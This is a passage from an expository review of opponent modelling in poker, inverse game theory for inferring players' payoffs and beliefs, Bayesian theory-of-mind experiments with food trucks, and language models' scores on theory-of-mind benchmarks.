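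The opponent-reading score is a weak measure of how accurately a model describes its opponent, because a comment can be specific and wrong. A better test would have the model predict the opponent's next action, or would compare its description with the frequencies in the record. Singla and colleagues also let some models keep their notes between sessions. GPT-5.4 won about 115 more chips per session with the notes, and Kimi K2 won about 109 fewer. With only ten pairs of sessions per model, these differences could easily be due to chance. If the effect on Kimi K2 is real, the model may have relied too heavily on out-of-date notes, like a Bayesian program with a bad prior.

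*Game Arena* instructed the models to maximize their expected winnings, to play close to equilibrium by default, and to depart from it only to exploit an opponent. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues explain that without such instructions a model could reasonably protect its chips or try to be entertaining, and its results would then not reflect its strength. A cautious player might be bad at judging odds or might dislike losing, and the organizers dealt with this ambiguity by specifying the models' goal.

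### Predicting Bob and knowing what he wants

Opponent-modelling programs don't need to separate an opponent's beliefs from his values. Ganzfried points out that the consistent method does not use either player's payoffs to model the opponent. A program using it would therefore build the same model of Bob from the same actions even if he were trying to lose. The program needs payoffs only to choose its response, and it uses its own, which the rules of the game provide.

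Safe exploitation doesn't depend on Bob's aims either. The program calculates its worst case over everything he could do, so the guarantee holds whether he wants to win, wants to lose, or isn't paying attention.

Suppose Bob nearly always folds when he has the Queen and Alice bets. Folding costs him the dollar he has already put in. Calling gains him two dollars if she has the Jack and loses him two if she has the King. If he wants money, he should call whenever he thinks more than a quarter of her bets are bluffs. He may fold because he underestimates how often she bluffs, or he may know how often she bluffs and enjoy letting her win. An opponent model contains only the probability that he folds, and a program playing against him should bluff in either case.

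Like Alice's friend, a friend playing Bob's cards for him would need to know why he folds, and so would anyone predicting how he will respond to new information. Alice might start showing her card after every successful bluff. Bob would then begin to call if he had underestimated how often she bluffs, but he would go on folding if he had been folding out of generosity. To predict which he would do, the program would have to infer the payoffs or beliefs behind his play, which is a different task from opponent modelling.

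Researchers do not always distinguish an opponent's preferences from his strategy. *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* describes the goal as responding to an opponent's "presumed preferences", but its method estimates a set of strategies that probably contains the opponent's own. This does no harm in a contest, because a player who knows that Bob folds too often can win his money without knowing why he folds. It would be a serious mistake in a program meant to act on Bob's behalf, which might treat his folding as something he wanted it to continue.

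## Inferring a player's payoffs or beliefs from play

A program that plays on Bob's behalf needs to account for why he calls or folds, which an opponent model does not. In inverse game theory, researchers try to infer such reasons by working back from people's play to the game they think they are in. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (2026) focuses on which utility functions could have produced the equilibrium play an observer sees. Some methods infer payoffs (a player's utility for each outcome) from play, while others take the payoffs as given and infer what the players believe or how careful they are.

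### One call, two explanations

Suppose Bob holds the Queen in Kuhn poker and Alice bets. He wins a showdown if she is bluffing with the Jack and loses if she has the King. Let q be the probability he gives to a bluff, P the pot including her bet, and c the price of a call. He may also be curious, so let b be what seeing her card is worth to him in dollars. Compared with folding, calling is worthwhile when

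qP − (1 − q)c + b > 0

The pot is three dollars and a call costs one. If q = 0.2 and b = 0.3, the left-hand side, or margin, is 0.6 − 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.1. If q = 0.275 and b = 0, the margin is also 0.825 − 0.725 = 0.1. The first Bob accepts an expected loss of 20 cents to satisfy his curiosity, while the second expects a profit of 10 cents. If Alice really bluffs 20 per cent of the time, a friend who knows this and plays Bob's hand for him should call for the first Bob and fold for the second.

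An observer could tell them apart by varying the pot and the price, provided that q stayed the same. Bob is indifferent when the margin is zero, which means that

P = [(1 − q)/q]·c − b/q

On a graph with the price on the horizontal axis and the pot on the vertical axis, this is a straight line with slope (1 − q)/q and intercept −b/q. Bob calls above the line and folds below it.

| | Curious Bob (q = 0.2, b = 0.3) | Suspicious Bob (q = 0.275, b = 0) |
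|---|---|---|
| Slope | 4 | 2.64 |
| Intercept | −1.5 | 0 |
| Smallest pot worth a one-dollar call | $2.50 | $2.64 |
| Smallest pot worth a two-dollar call | $6.50 | $5.27 |

The smallest pot Bob will accept at each of two prices determines the line. Its slope gives his belief, and its intercept gives the value of his curiosity.

In ordinary poker, however, the price of a call changes because Alice chooses a different bet, and her bet is evidence about her hand. At equilibrium, she bluffs just often enough to leave Bob indifferent between calling and folding. With two dollars already in the pot, a quarter of her one-dollar bets are bluffs, and a third of her two-dollar bets. Bob might instead think that big bets are less likely to be bluffs than small ones. Suppose he isn't curious, and believes the chance of a bluff is 28.6 per cent when a call costs one dollar and 23.5 per cent when it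 costs two. His smallest acceptable pots are then $2.50 and $6.50, the same as curious Bob's.

The observer therefore needs a change in the stakes that is unrelated to the cards. For example, the house could roll dice after Alice bets, then add a random sum to the pot and a random fee to the price of a call. Bob would see the result before deciding. Alice bet without knowing the roll, so he learns nothing about her hand from it, and q should be the same after every roll.

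Doubling all the stakes before the deal is simpler. Curious Bob's margin falls to −0.1, so he folds, while suspicious Bob's rises to 0.2, so he still calls. But Bob might expect Alice to bluff less when more money is at stake, which would change q again. Even the dice work only if Bob's curiosity is worth the same amount throughout and a dollar is worth the same to him whether or not Alice is bluffing.

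### Noisy equilibrium

Most inverse game theorists have only records of play, without dice. They usually fill in q, Bob's belief about how often Alice bluffs, by assuming equilibrium, which makes q equal to her actual bluffing frequency. This is the rational-expectations assumption applied to an opponent.

To allow for mistakes, many of them use the quantal response equilibrium. Each player chooses an action a with a probability proportional to

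exp(U(a)/λ)

where U(a) is the action's expected payoff against the other player's actual policy, and λ is the amount of noise. A player with λ close to zero nearly always takes the best action, and one with a very large λ chooses almost at random. If λ is one dollar, a margin of 0.1 makes Bob call 52 per cent of the time.

Noise helps the observer because the frequency of calls now depends on the size of the margin as well as its sign, but it still leaves too many unknowns. In a game where each player has ten actions, the payoff table has 100 entries, but the two players' policies give only 18 independent equations. Researchers therefore usually assume that payoffs depend on a few known features, such as money or travel time, and estimate only the weight of each. Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, prove that play determines these weights uniquely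 if and only if the equations contain as many independent pieces of information as there are weights. Play in the ten-action game can therefore determine at most 18 weights.

The form of the noise also matters. *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* (2025) cites a classical result that a noisy equilibrium can explain any play in which every action sometimes occurs, provided the noise can take any form. Unrestricted noise is then as flexible as a planner that can produce any policy from any reward function.

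### Learning the deck from the betting

Ling, Fang and Kolter (2018), in *What Game Are We Playing?*, fixed λ at 1 and built a program that learns unknown parts of a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The program starts with estimates of the missing quantities, solves for the game's noisy equilibrium, and compares the predicted probabilities with the players' actions. It then calculates a small change to the estimates that would improve the fit, applies it, and repeats.

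One of their tests used a poker game with four cards, numbered 1 to 4, in which the opening stakes and the bets were all 10. The deck was stacked so that some cards came up more often than others. The program knew the payoffs but had to learn the weight dᵢ of each card i. The first player received card i and the second card j with probability

dᵢ · dⱼ/(1 − dᵢ)

The weights affect how players should bet. If the weights are equal and the first player holds the 3, the second player has the 4 a third of the time. If the weights are 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, the second player has it only a seventh of the time, so the first player can call more freely with a 3. An observer who sees such calls can infer that the 4 is rare.

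Ling and colleagues tested their program on three randomly stacked decks, with five training sets for each. As the amount of training data grew, the mean squared error (the average of the squared differences from the true values) fell for both the card weights and the players' strategies. In a separate test on rock-paper-scissors with unequal prizes, increasing the data from 2,000 games to 5,000 improved the predicted strategies but not the estimated payoffs.

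Ling and colleagues acknowledge that counting cards would be an easier way to learn a fixed deck, but suggest that their method could learn the deck players believe in, which may differ from the real one. Their simulated players knew the true weights, so the experiment tested only whether the program could recover a correct belief that both players shared. The method also depends on knowing the payoffs. If a player called too often with the 3 out of curiosity, the program would infer that the player thought the 4 was rare.

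Another of their tests shows how much an observer can gain by assuming that players understand each other. A defender divided five guards between two targets, and an attacker chose which target to attack. The program inferred what each target was worth to the attacker from the defender's choices alone. This works because a defender at equilibrium guards each target according to how much it tempts the attacker. If a real defender misjudged the attacker's values, the program would reproduce that error in its estimate of them.

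### Payoff scale and noise

Fixing λ at 1 hides another ambiguity. If we multiply every payoff and λ by the same positive number k, the probabilities stay the same, because

kU(a)/(kλ) = U(a)/λ

Scaling up the payoffs therefore affects play in the same way as reducing the noise. Bob calls 73 per cent of the time whether his margin and λ are both 0.1 or both 1. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, describe the two possibilities as a very rational player in a low-stakes game and a very irrational one in a high-stakes game.

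Bob's erratic play could mean that he is careless with something important to him or that he has little at stake. He prefers the same outcomes either way, but the difference matters to someone who has to weigh his interests against Alice's.

A negative k also satisfies the equation. It describes a player with the opposite payoffs who favours worse actions, like the reversed planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof. Researchers exclude this possibility by requiring λ to be positive, which amounts to the normative assumption that people choose better actions more often than worse ones.

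Virk and colleagues wanted to estimate the payoffs without knowing λ. They simulated games with ten actions per player, five payoff features, a true λ of 2, and weights whose squares summed to 1. The table gives the average error in the estimated weights after 10,000 observations of play.

| What the method assumes | Error in the payoff weights |
|---|---|
| Correct λ of 2 | 0.140 |
| λ of 1 | 0.503 |
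| λ of 4 | 1.045 |
| Correct overall size of the weights, λ unknown | 0.124 |

Nearly all the error in the middle two rows comes from the scale. An observer who assumes half the true noise will estimate weights at half their true size, an error of 0.5 even with perfect data, and one who assumes twice the true noise will make an error of 1. The method in the last row avoids this error because it starts with the correct size of the weights, so it relies on an assumption about their size instead of the noise. When Virk and colleagues gave it the wrong size, it still recovered the relative importance of the features.

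Ling, Fang and Kolter (2019), in *Large Scale Learning of Agent Rationality in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, reversed their earlier approach by holding the payoffs fixed and estimating the noise. They allowed λ to differ between players and between stages of a game, and rescaling the payoffs cannot reproduce all such differences. Suppose a careful player and a careless one play rock-paper-scissors, with prizes that depend on the winning move but not on who wins. Their policies will differ, but if they had the same λ, their policies would be identical however large the prizes were.

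They also applied the model to people playing a one-player card game. Four cards lay face down in two rows, and the player guessed which row had the higher total. A correct guess earned 60 points and a wrong one lost 50. Players could spend points to turn over cards before guessing. Log-loss, a measure of prediction error, was 1.833 for a model that chose at random and 1.422 when a separate λ was estimated for each stage.

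When Ling and colleagues' model included age and education, people with more education and people from their mid-twenties through their thirties appeared more rational. But adding this information reduced the log-loss only to 1.419, so the pattern is weak evidence about who plays well. The model also assumed that everyone wanted only points, so someone who enjoyed turning over cards, and therefore had a positive b like curious Bob, would appear less rational because of that enjoyment.

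### Predicting play without settling the payoffs

If all payoffs were zero, every action would be equally good and any behaviour would be rational. A program that looks for payoffs compatible with observed behaviour could therefore stop at zero and learn nothing. *Computational Rationalization* (Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, 2011) avoids choosing among compatible payoffs. Its inverse equilibrium method uses regret, which here means the most a player could have gained by a systematic change, such as taking the motorway whenever they took the back road. The program looks for predictions that give players no more regret than their observed behaviour does, whatever weights they put on the known features. It picks the most random of these predictions to avoid adding patterns without evidence.

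The method was tested on seven simulated drivers, each with four routes home, who cared mainly about time and a little about petrol. There were more than 16,000 possible combinations of routes, but the method came close to its best accuracy after 16 observations. Estimating how often each combination occurred took about 10,000 observations to become more accurate than the method.

The program could also predict behaviour after the game changed, which simple counting cannot do. When the experimenters added a new road, the program's log-loss was 3.09, compared with 4.18 for a rival that also used the features. Random guessing would have scored about 6.8 and a perfect model about 2.7. This is good evidence that knowing which features matter helps to predict behaviour, but the experimenters chose both the drivers' preferences and the program's list of features, and an observer of real drivers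 would have to guess that list.

### Changing what the other player does

Watching Bob respond to a single policy may never reveal his payoffs, even if he knows the policy exactly. Suppose he knows that Alice bluffs 20 per cent of the time. Curious Bob gains an extra 0.3 from any call, while vengeful Bob gains an extra 1.5 only when he catches a bluff. Vengeful Bob's expected gain from this extra payoff is 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3, the same as curious Bob's, so both have a margin of 0.1 and call equally often. If Alice starts to bluff 40 per cent of the time and Bob knows it, the margins become 0.9 for curious Bob and 1.2 for vengeful Bob. With a λ of 1, curious Bob calls 71 per cent of the time and vengeful Bob 77 per cent.

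Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, prove that this problem can make every method of learning from passive observation fail. They study games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds. In some of these games, watching the follower respond to one fixed policy cannot reliably bring the leader's loss below a certain level, even with unlimited data. In their own method, the leader tries different policies, choosing those that should reveal most about the follower's payoffs. The loss from not knowing the payoffs then shrinks at least roughly as fast as 1/√K, where K is the number of rounds.

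This works only if the follower knows each new policy. If Alice starts bluffing more and Bob does not notice, an observer who assumes he noticed will wrongly attribute his unchanged play to his payoffs.

Economists face a harder version of the problem with firms that compete for years, because a firm's choice depends on future profits as well as present ones. Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, calculate how much the circumstances must change to reveal a firm's payoffs. Let M be the number of states the market can be in, and K the number of features that describe how a rival's actions affect the firm. The observer needs to see the rival follow at least

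(MK − 1)/(M − 1)

different policies, rounded up. With two states and one rival that either enters the market or stays out, K is 2 and the answer is three. If the payoffs can take any form, the observer also needs to see the market change under two different sets of rules, and extra policies cannot make up for a missing set of rules. The firm's own payoffs must stay the same throughout.

Three policies may be enough in theory but useless in practice if they are too similar. If a rival enters 50.0, 50.1 and 50.2 per cent of the time, for example, the observer would need an enormous amount of data. When the rival's policies vary a tenth as much, the observer needs about 100 times as much data, or about 10,000 times as much if the payoff depends on two rivals jointly.

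Liu and Lin found this problem in records of American Airlines and Southwest, where Southwest's effect on American's payoffs is identifiable but the data barely measure it. Southwest was active on the routes they studied 95.4 per cent of the time, so there was little evidence of how American behaved without it. Even the most favourable estimate of the effect had a margin of uncertainty 52.7 units wide, while American's observed behaviour varied over only 8.9 units. Narrowing the margin to 8.9 units would take about 35 times as much information.

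### Players who misjudge each other

The methods differ in what they learn and what they take as given.

| Method | What it learns | What it takes as given |
|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues (2018), poker test | The weights of the cards | Payoffs and noise |
| Ling and colleagues (2019) | Noise for each player and stage | Payoffs |
| Virk and colleagues | Payoff weights and noise | Features and the overall size of the weights |
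| Waugh and colleagues | Predictions for the same game or similar ones | Features, and a link between regret in the old and new games |
| Bergerault and colleagues | The follower's payoffs | Features and a fixed level of noise |
| Liu and Lin | A firm's payoffs | How much it values the future, and payoffs that stay the same |

All six judge a player's choices against what the other players actually do. In effect, this assumes that players' beliefs about each other are correct, so a player's false beliefs can be mistaken for tastes. For example, if Alice really bluffs 20 per cent of the time, an observer who assumes Bob knows this will mistake suspicious Bob for curious Bob.

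To avoid this mistake, *Identification of Firms' Beliefs in Structural Models of Market Competition* (Aguirregabiria, 2020) lets firms hold any beliefs about their competitors. The method needs something that changes one firm's costs or revenue without directly affecting another firm's profits. In poker, a sponsor could publicly offer Alice a bonus for each successful bluff. The bonus gives her a reason to bluff more but does not change what Bob wins or loses by calling. If he starts to call more often, his belief about her must have changed.

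Suppose Bob's λ is 1 and seeing Alice's card is worth 0.3 to him. In the last column of the table, he thinks she bluffs only 30 per cent of the time when the bonus is large.

| Bonus | Alice's true bluffing rate | Bob's calls if his beliefs are correct | Bob's calls if he underrates the large bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 43% | 43% |
| Small | 20% | 52% | 52% |
| Large | 40% | 71% | 62% |

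The observer first converts each calling frequency into its log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of a call to the chance of a fold. In this model, the log-odds equal the margin divided by λ. If Bob's beliefs are correct, the log-odds are −0.3 with no bonus, 0.1 with the small bonus and 0.9 with the large one. The large bonus raises them by 1.2 and the small one by 0.4, a ratio of three to one. Alice's true bluffing rate rises in the same ratio, by 30 and 10 percentage points. If Bob underrates the effect of the large bonus, the ratio for his calls is only two to one, so the observer can detect his mistake without knowing b or λ.

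But some mistakes pass this test. If Bob always thought Alice bluffed half as often as she does, the ratio would still be three to one. The observer needs to know what Bob actually believes at two levels of the bonus. If Bob is right about Alice's bluffing rate when there is no bonus and when it is small, his calls at those levels reveal both b and λ. The observer can then work out that Bob puts her bluffing rate at 30 per cent when the bonus is large.

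Aguirregabiria and Magesan (2020), in *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games*, used this approach to study where fast-food chains opened restaurants in the UK. They assumed that a competitor's existing restaurants did not directly affect a chain's profits but could affect what the chain expected the competitor to do next. They also assumed that a chain had correct beliefs about its competitor in areas near the competitor's restaurants, but allowed it to have any beliefs about areas farther away.

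A study of fast-food chains' location choices found significant evidence of biased beliefs, which *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) attributes to Burger King. Assuming that all beliefs were correct made the estimate of how much competition reduced profits substantially too small. If a chain enters an area because it does not expect a competitor there, an observer who thinks it did expect one will conclude that it does not much mind competition. Correcting for biased beliefs depends on the chains being right about nearby areas, which their location choices alone cannot establish.

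## Experiments on how people infer beliefs and desires together

Economists needed records of many openings and an assumption about which of a restaurant chain's beliefs were correct to separate its beliefs from its payoffs. People try to do the same after watching a stranger for a few seconds. When someone opens a door, looks inside, closes it and walks away, most observers conclude that the person wanted something and had expected to find it there. Psychologists call the ability to make such inferences theory of mind, and they usually say "desires" where an economist would say utilities or payoffs.

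### A model of the observer

In the Bayesian theory of mind, the observer assumes that an agent plans sensibly given what it can see, and uses Bayes's rule to work back from the agent's actions to its beliefs and desires. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, divide this assumption into three parts. The agent sees whatever is in its line of sight, revises its beliefs rationally in the light of what it sees, and chooses actions that it expects to satisfy its desires at little cost. For a single action A, the observer calculates

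P(B₀, B₁, D, O, S | A) ∝ P(A | B₁, D) · P(B₁ | O, B₀) · P(O | S) · P(B₀, D, S)

The last factor is the observer's prior probability for each combination of initial belief B₀, desires D and situation S. From right to left, the other factors are the probabilities that the agent sees O in that situation, that seeing O changes its belief from B₀ to B₁, and that an agent with belief B₁ and desires D would take action A. The result is a probability for each combination of beliefs and desires, so learning about one can change the observer's estimate of the other.

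The model allows for small mistakes with the same noise formula as the quantal response equilibrium, which excludes contrary planners by assumption.

A single action can still have many explanations. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) gives the example of Harold, who walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He may have thought it was open, or he may have been almost sure it was closed but needed a book badly enough to try anyway. If he is carrying a book due back tomorrow, he may have known the library was closed and come to use the drop box.

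### The food trucks

Both papers test the model with the same imaginary campus. A student leaves an office to look for lunch. A Korean, a Lebanese and a Mexican food truck visit the campus, but there are only two parking spots, so at least one truck is always missing. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot. A building hides the far spot, which may hold the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing.

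Participants watched short overhead animations. They could see both spots, and grey shading showed which parts of the campus the student could not see. After each animation, they used seven-point scales to rate how much the student liked each truck and how strongly the student had believed, before setting off, that the far spot held the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing.

The 78 scenes varied the shape of the building, the student's starting point and route, and whether there was a truck in the far spot. Some animations stopped when the student first saw the far spot, and the rest continued until the student ate. Seventeen people from MIT's pool of research participants took part, and the researchers excluded one who had not understood the instructions.

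### A detour in numbers

In one scene, the student walks past the Korean truck to the corner of the building, sees the Lebanese truck in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean one. Participants concluded that she liked Mexican food best and Lebanese food least, and that she had expected to find the Mexican truck, which never appears on the screen.

A simplified version of the scene shows how they could reach this conclusion. Suppose the Korean truck is 3 steps from the office, the corner is 5 steps further on, and the far spot is 3 steps beyond the corner. Each step lowers the student's utility by 1 unit, as in the 2011 model. K, L and M are the utilities of eating at each truck, and p is the probability she initially assigns to the Mexican truck being in the far spot. The calculation leaves out noise.

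Her decision at the corner is easier to interpret because she can see the Lebanese truck, so the observer knows what she believes. (Alice's glimpse of Bob's cards would help an observer for the same reason.) Going back to the Korean truck is worth K − 5 to her, and going on is worth L − 3. She goes back, so K must exceed L by more than 2.

Her earlier decision to pass the Korean truck depends on p. Stopping there would have given her K − 3. If she checks the far spot, she ends up with M − 11 if the Mexican truck is there, and with K − 13 if it isn't and she has to walk back. Checking is worthwhile when

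p(M − 11) + (1 − p)(K − 13) > K − 3

which simplifies to

p(M − K + 2) > 10

Since p cannot exceed 1, M must exceed K by more than 8. The observer can now rank all three trucks without knowing how confident she was.

We still can't separate the strength of her belief from the strength of her desire, because only their combination matters. M must exceed K by more than 10.5 if p was 0.8, and by more than 48 if p was 0.2. The table shows what she would do for nine pairs of belief and desire, in all of which she likes the Lebanese truck much less than the Korean one.

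| | M is 20 below K | M is 20 above K | M is 60 above K |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.2 | Straight to Korean truck | Straight to Korean truck | Detour |
| p = 0.5 | Straight to Korean truck | Detour | Detour |
| p = 0.8 | Straight to Korean truck | Detour | Detour |

She eats Korean food in all nine cases because the Mexican truck is not there, so an observer who saw only her final choice could not rule out any of the pairs. An observer who also saw the detour could rule out four. If the observer first thought all nine equally likely, seeing the detour raises the probability that M is 60 above K from 33 to 60 per cent and lowers the probability that p was 0.2 from 33 to 20 per cent. If the observer later learns that M is only 20 above K, p = 0.2 becomes impossible.

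This inference depends on knowing what she could see and how much she dislikes walking. If she could see the far spot from her office, she knew that the Mexican truck was missing, so she cannot have made the detour in the hope of finding it. If each step lowered her utility by 2 units, M would have to exceed K by more than 36 at p = 0.5, instead of 18. If she enjoyed walking, she might have made the detour just for the walk.

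The observer's prior, rather than either of these assumptions, separates a strong belief from a strong desire. Suppose a second observer had initially given p = 0.2 a probability of 80 per cent, and the other two values 10 per cent each. After the same detour, this observer would put the probability of p = 0.2 at 67 per cent and the probability that M is 60 above K at 83 per cent. The second observer would conclude that she probably expected not to find the Mexican truck but wanted Mexican food so much that she looked anyway, whereas the first thinks she probably had a fair hope of finding it. Baker and colleagues gave their model an evenly spaced range of beliefs, and utilities from −20 to 100 for each truck.

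If the far spot had been empty, her return would have been harder to interpret, because she could have been hoping for either the Lebanese or the Mexican truck. In such scenes, neither the model nor the participants could infer which of the two she preferred.

### How closely the model matched people

In 2011, Baker and colleagues analysed only the 54 scenes that ended with a meal, because many participants had found the interrupted ones confusing. The model's predictions correlated with participants' average ratings at 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs. The 2017 analysis covered 73 scenes, including interrupted ones, and the correlations were 0.91 and 0.78. Both papers describe 17 participants with the same mix of men and women, one exclusion and the same 78 scenes. The later figures therefore appear to come from a fuller analysis of the same data rather than from a replication.

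Baker and colleagues also compared the full model with three simpler ones. In the first, the student always knows where every truck is. In the second, walking takes no effort. The third doesn't represent beliefs or desires, and uses ten fitted weights to convert the student's movements towards each spot into ratings.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Cart positions (second experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
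| Bayesian theory of mind | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Student knows where every truck is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The first two rival models predict people's judgments about beliefs very poorly, as the worked example suggests. A student who knew where the trucks were would have no reason to look behind the building, and if walking took no effort, the student would look there even with hardly any hope of finding a better truck. In another rival model, from 2011, the student has beliefs but never updates them. Its correlations with people's judgments were 0.61 for desires and 0.39 for beliefs. It could account for a change of direction only if the student started with very strange beliefs.

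The movement cues are a more serious alternative to the full model, because they predicted belief ratings about as well. The belief ratings alone are therefore weak evidence that people reason about plans and perception. The argument for the full model is that it also predicts desires, and does so without ten weights fitted to the answers.

The correlation of 0.91 for desires also needs qualifying, because it comes almost entirely from the model distinguishing between seven types of scene, such as "goes straight to the near truck" and "checks the far spot and returns". Participants gave nearly the same desire ratings to every scene of a given type. Once Baker and colleagues accounted for type, the model's remaining predictions had a correlation of only 0.07 with the ratings. Belief ratings varied more within each type, and the model predicted some of that variation, with a correlation of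 0.28.

The 2011 paper suggests why beliefs are harder to infer. When a thirsty woman reaches for a glass, her hand moves towards what she wants, but no movement points as directly to what she thinks is in the glass. Infants can infer goals from actions at five months, but children don't robustly understand false beliefs until about age four.

The second 2017 experiment held a customer's desires fixed and tested what people inferred about the world. Its 176 online participants learned that the customer preferred an Afghan food cart to a Burmese one, and the Burmese to a Colombian one. The Afghan and Burmese carts might be closed. The customer could see the carts as he came to them, but the participants had to infer from his route which cart was where.

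In one of the 19 scenes, the customer sees the north cart, walks west, looks, and returns to eat at the north cart. The north cart must be Burmese, because he wouldn't have left the Afghan cart, and he would have checked the east cart before settling for the Colombian one, his last choice. The west cart must be Afghan and closed, because otherwise he would have eaten there or gone on looking for the Afghan cart. Participants overwhelmingly reached the same answer. The movement cues did much worse on this task, even with 48 fitted weights. This is better evidence that people reason about what the customer saw and wanted.

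### Agreement without a right answer

The student in these experiments is a moving shape whose path the researchers drew. She has no real beliefs or desires, so participants' ratings cannot be right or wrong about her. A high correlation between their ratings and the model's is evidence that people reason roughly as the model does, but not that either would be right about a real student. A real student might, for example, have avoided the Korean truck because a colleague was there.

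Participants also learned the rules of the scene before they started, including exactly what the student could see. This gave them two of the assumptions that make the problem solvable. Observers of real people have to guess how far someone can see, how much effort walking takes them and what they already know.

Agents who make mistakes cause the most trouble in theory but have been tested the least. In five of the 78 scenes, the student went the long way round the building when a shorter route would have been better whatever she believed or wanted. These scenes produced most of the largest disagreements between model and participants in 2011, and the 2017 analysis left them out. The published fit of 0.91 therefore covers only behaviour that a rational student could have produced.

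Baker and colleagues acknowledge that people often violate expected utility theory, but suggest that they may plan well when walking towards food, a problem that is old in evolutionary terms. Observers may then also assume rationality in settings where people plan badly, such as choosing between lotteries. In those settings, the model could accurately describe how people judge each other even though those judgments were wrong. A program that used people's shared assumptions to choose between explanations would make the same mistakes.

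### Reactions to an outcome

Observers usually see more than an agent's path, such as her emotional reactions. Wu, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions*, studied what people infer from these reactions, varying whether the agent wanted, expected and caused an outcome. Participants could infer what she wanted in every condition. When she only watched the outcome, how well they could infer what she had believed depended on whether they saw her react only to the actual outcome or also to the expected one. When she caused the outcome, their judgments also depended on how probable her action was.

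In the food truck example, one reaction may not be enough to infer both what the student wants and what she expected. If she frowns on seeing the Lebanese truck, she probably doesn't want Lebanese food, but she may or may not have expected it. If she was smiling as she walked to the corner and frowned when she saw the truck, she probably expected something better.

Children show a similar difference between inferring desires and inferring beliefs. Wu and Schulz (2017), in *Inferring Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Reactions to Anticipated and Observed Events*, tested 122 children with an average age of five. When a character looked equally happy, or equally unhappy, about both the expected and the actual outcome, the children could tell what she wanted but could not consistently tell what she had believed.

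Facial expressions can help separate beliefs from desires because expressions depend on both differently than choices do. But inferring desires from expressions requires assuming that people look pleased when they get what they want. If the student smiled at disappointments, an observer who assumed this would infer the opposite of what she wanted.

### Language models as observers

In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) showed all 78 food-truck scenes to AI models that can process both text and images, and compared the models' ratings with the original human averages. GPT-4o's ratings barely correlated with people's (−0.03 for beliefs and 0.15 for desires). OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, reached 0.52 for beliefs and 0.45 for desires.

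Their system, LIRAS, reached correlations of 0.80 and 0.75. A small language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, turns the instructions and images into a formal description of the campus and the student, and a separate program then does the Bayesian inference. When Gemini answered from the same description without that program, the correlations fell to 0.03 and 0.19, so reading the pictures was not its only difficulty. Ying and colleagues measure agreement with people because, they note, this kind of task has no true answer.

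A text version of the detour produced a similar result. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) describes a diner who passes an open Chinese restaurant, finds the Japanese one closed and returns to the Chinese one. The path suggests that the diner prefers Japanese food, then Chinese, then Mexican. Given 20 possible explanations, GPT-4o gave this one a probability of 1.2 per cent when asked directly and 11.9 per cent when told to reason step by step. The figure rose to 48.4 per cent when GPT-4o estimated how likely each move was under each explanation and a Bayesian procedure combined the estimates. With two other prompting methods, GPT-4o became more confident that the diner liked Chinese food best, as if the final choice were the only evidence.

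Other tests have official answers, so researchers can score accuracy. MMToM-QA contains 600 two-choice questions about people searching for things in simulated homes. Half are about what the person believes, and half are about what the person is looking for. *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) and *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (Yi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) both used it to compare models working alone with models that had extra help.

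| Observer | Belief questions correct | Goal questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 98.0% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 with Liao and colleagues' method | 99.7% | 91.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 93.3% | 51.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Yi and colleagues' method | 92.7% | 89.0% |

Working alone, both models answered belief questions about as well as people, but did no better than chance on goals. This reverses the pattern in the food-truck ratings, where beliefs were harder to infer. The reason is probably that the two tasks ask about different kinds of belief. An observer can often work out where someone thinks an object is by tracking what that person has seen, but the food-truck participants had to use a person's walk to infer a belief that nothing on the screen had caused.

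Both methods help the model keep track of who knows what. Liao and colleagues store a separate record of what each person has seen, heard and done, then adjust the scores of possible explanations according to which evidence is relevant to them. In a test in which someone moved an object while another character was away, adding these records raised accuracy about that character's belief from 22 to 99 per cent. The model correctly identified the object's real location in every case, with or without the records. Its errors came from assuming that the character had the same information it did.

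Yi and colleagues have a language model translate the story into a list of actions, and an ordinary program then works out where everything is after each action. They conclude that such tests mainly measure whether a model can keep track of events. Better tracking explains much of the improvement on goals, but some errors remain even when the record of events is correct. Of 40 wrong answers they examined from GPT-4o on two tests, 27 were failures of reasoning about beliefs or alternatives. In one, Karen opens a microwave, sees some chips and leaves them there, and GPT-4o answered that she was looking for chips. An observer in the food-truck experiment who made the same mistake would decide that the student had been hoping for the Lebanese truck.

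The two teams' figures are not strictly comparable. GPT-4o alone scored 32.3 per cent on goals in Liao and colleagues' test and 43.5 per cent in Yi and colleagues', so how researchers present the material affects the score. Both scores are worse than a coin toss, which suggests that the model consistently misread the evidence. Companies have since released stronger models, and the gap between scores on beliefs and goals may already be smaller. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) found that models trained to reason before answering handle reworded tests better. The researchers attribute this to greater reliability rather than a new kind of social reasoning.

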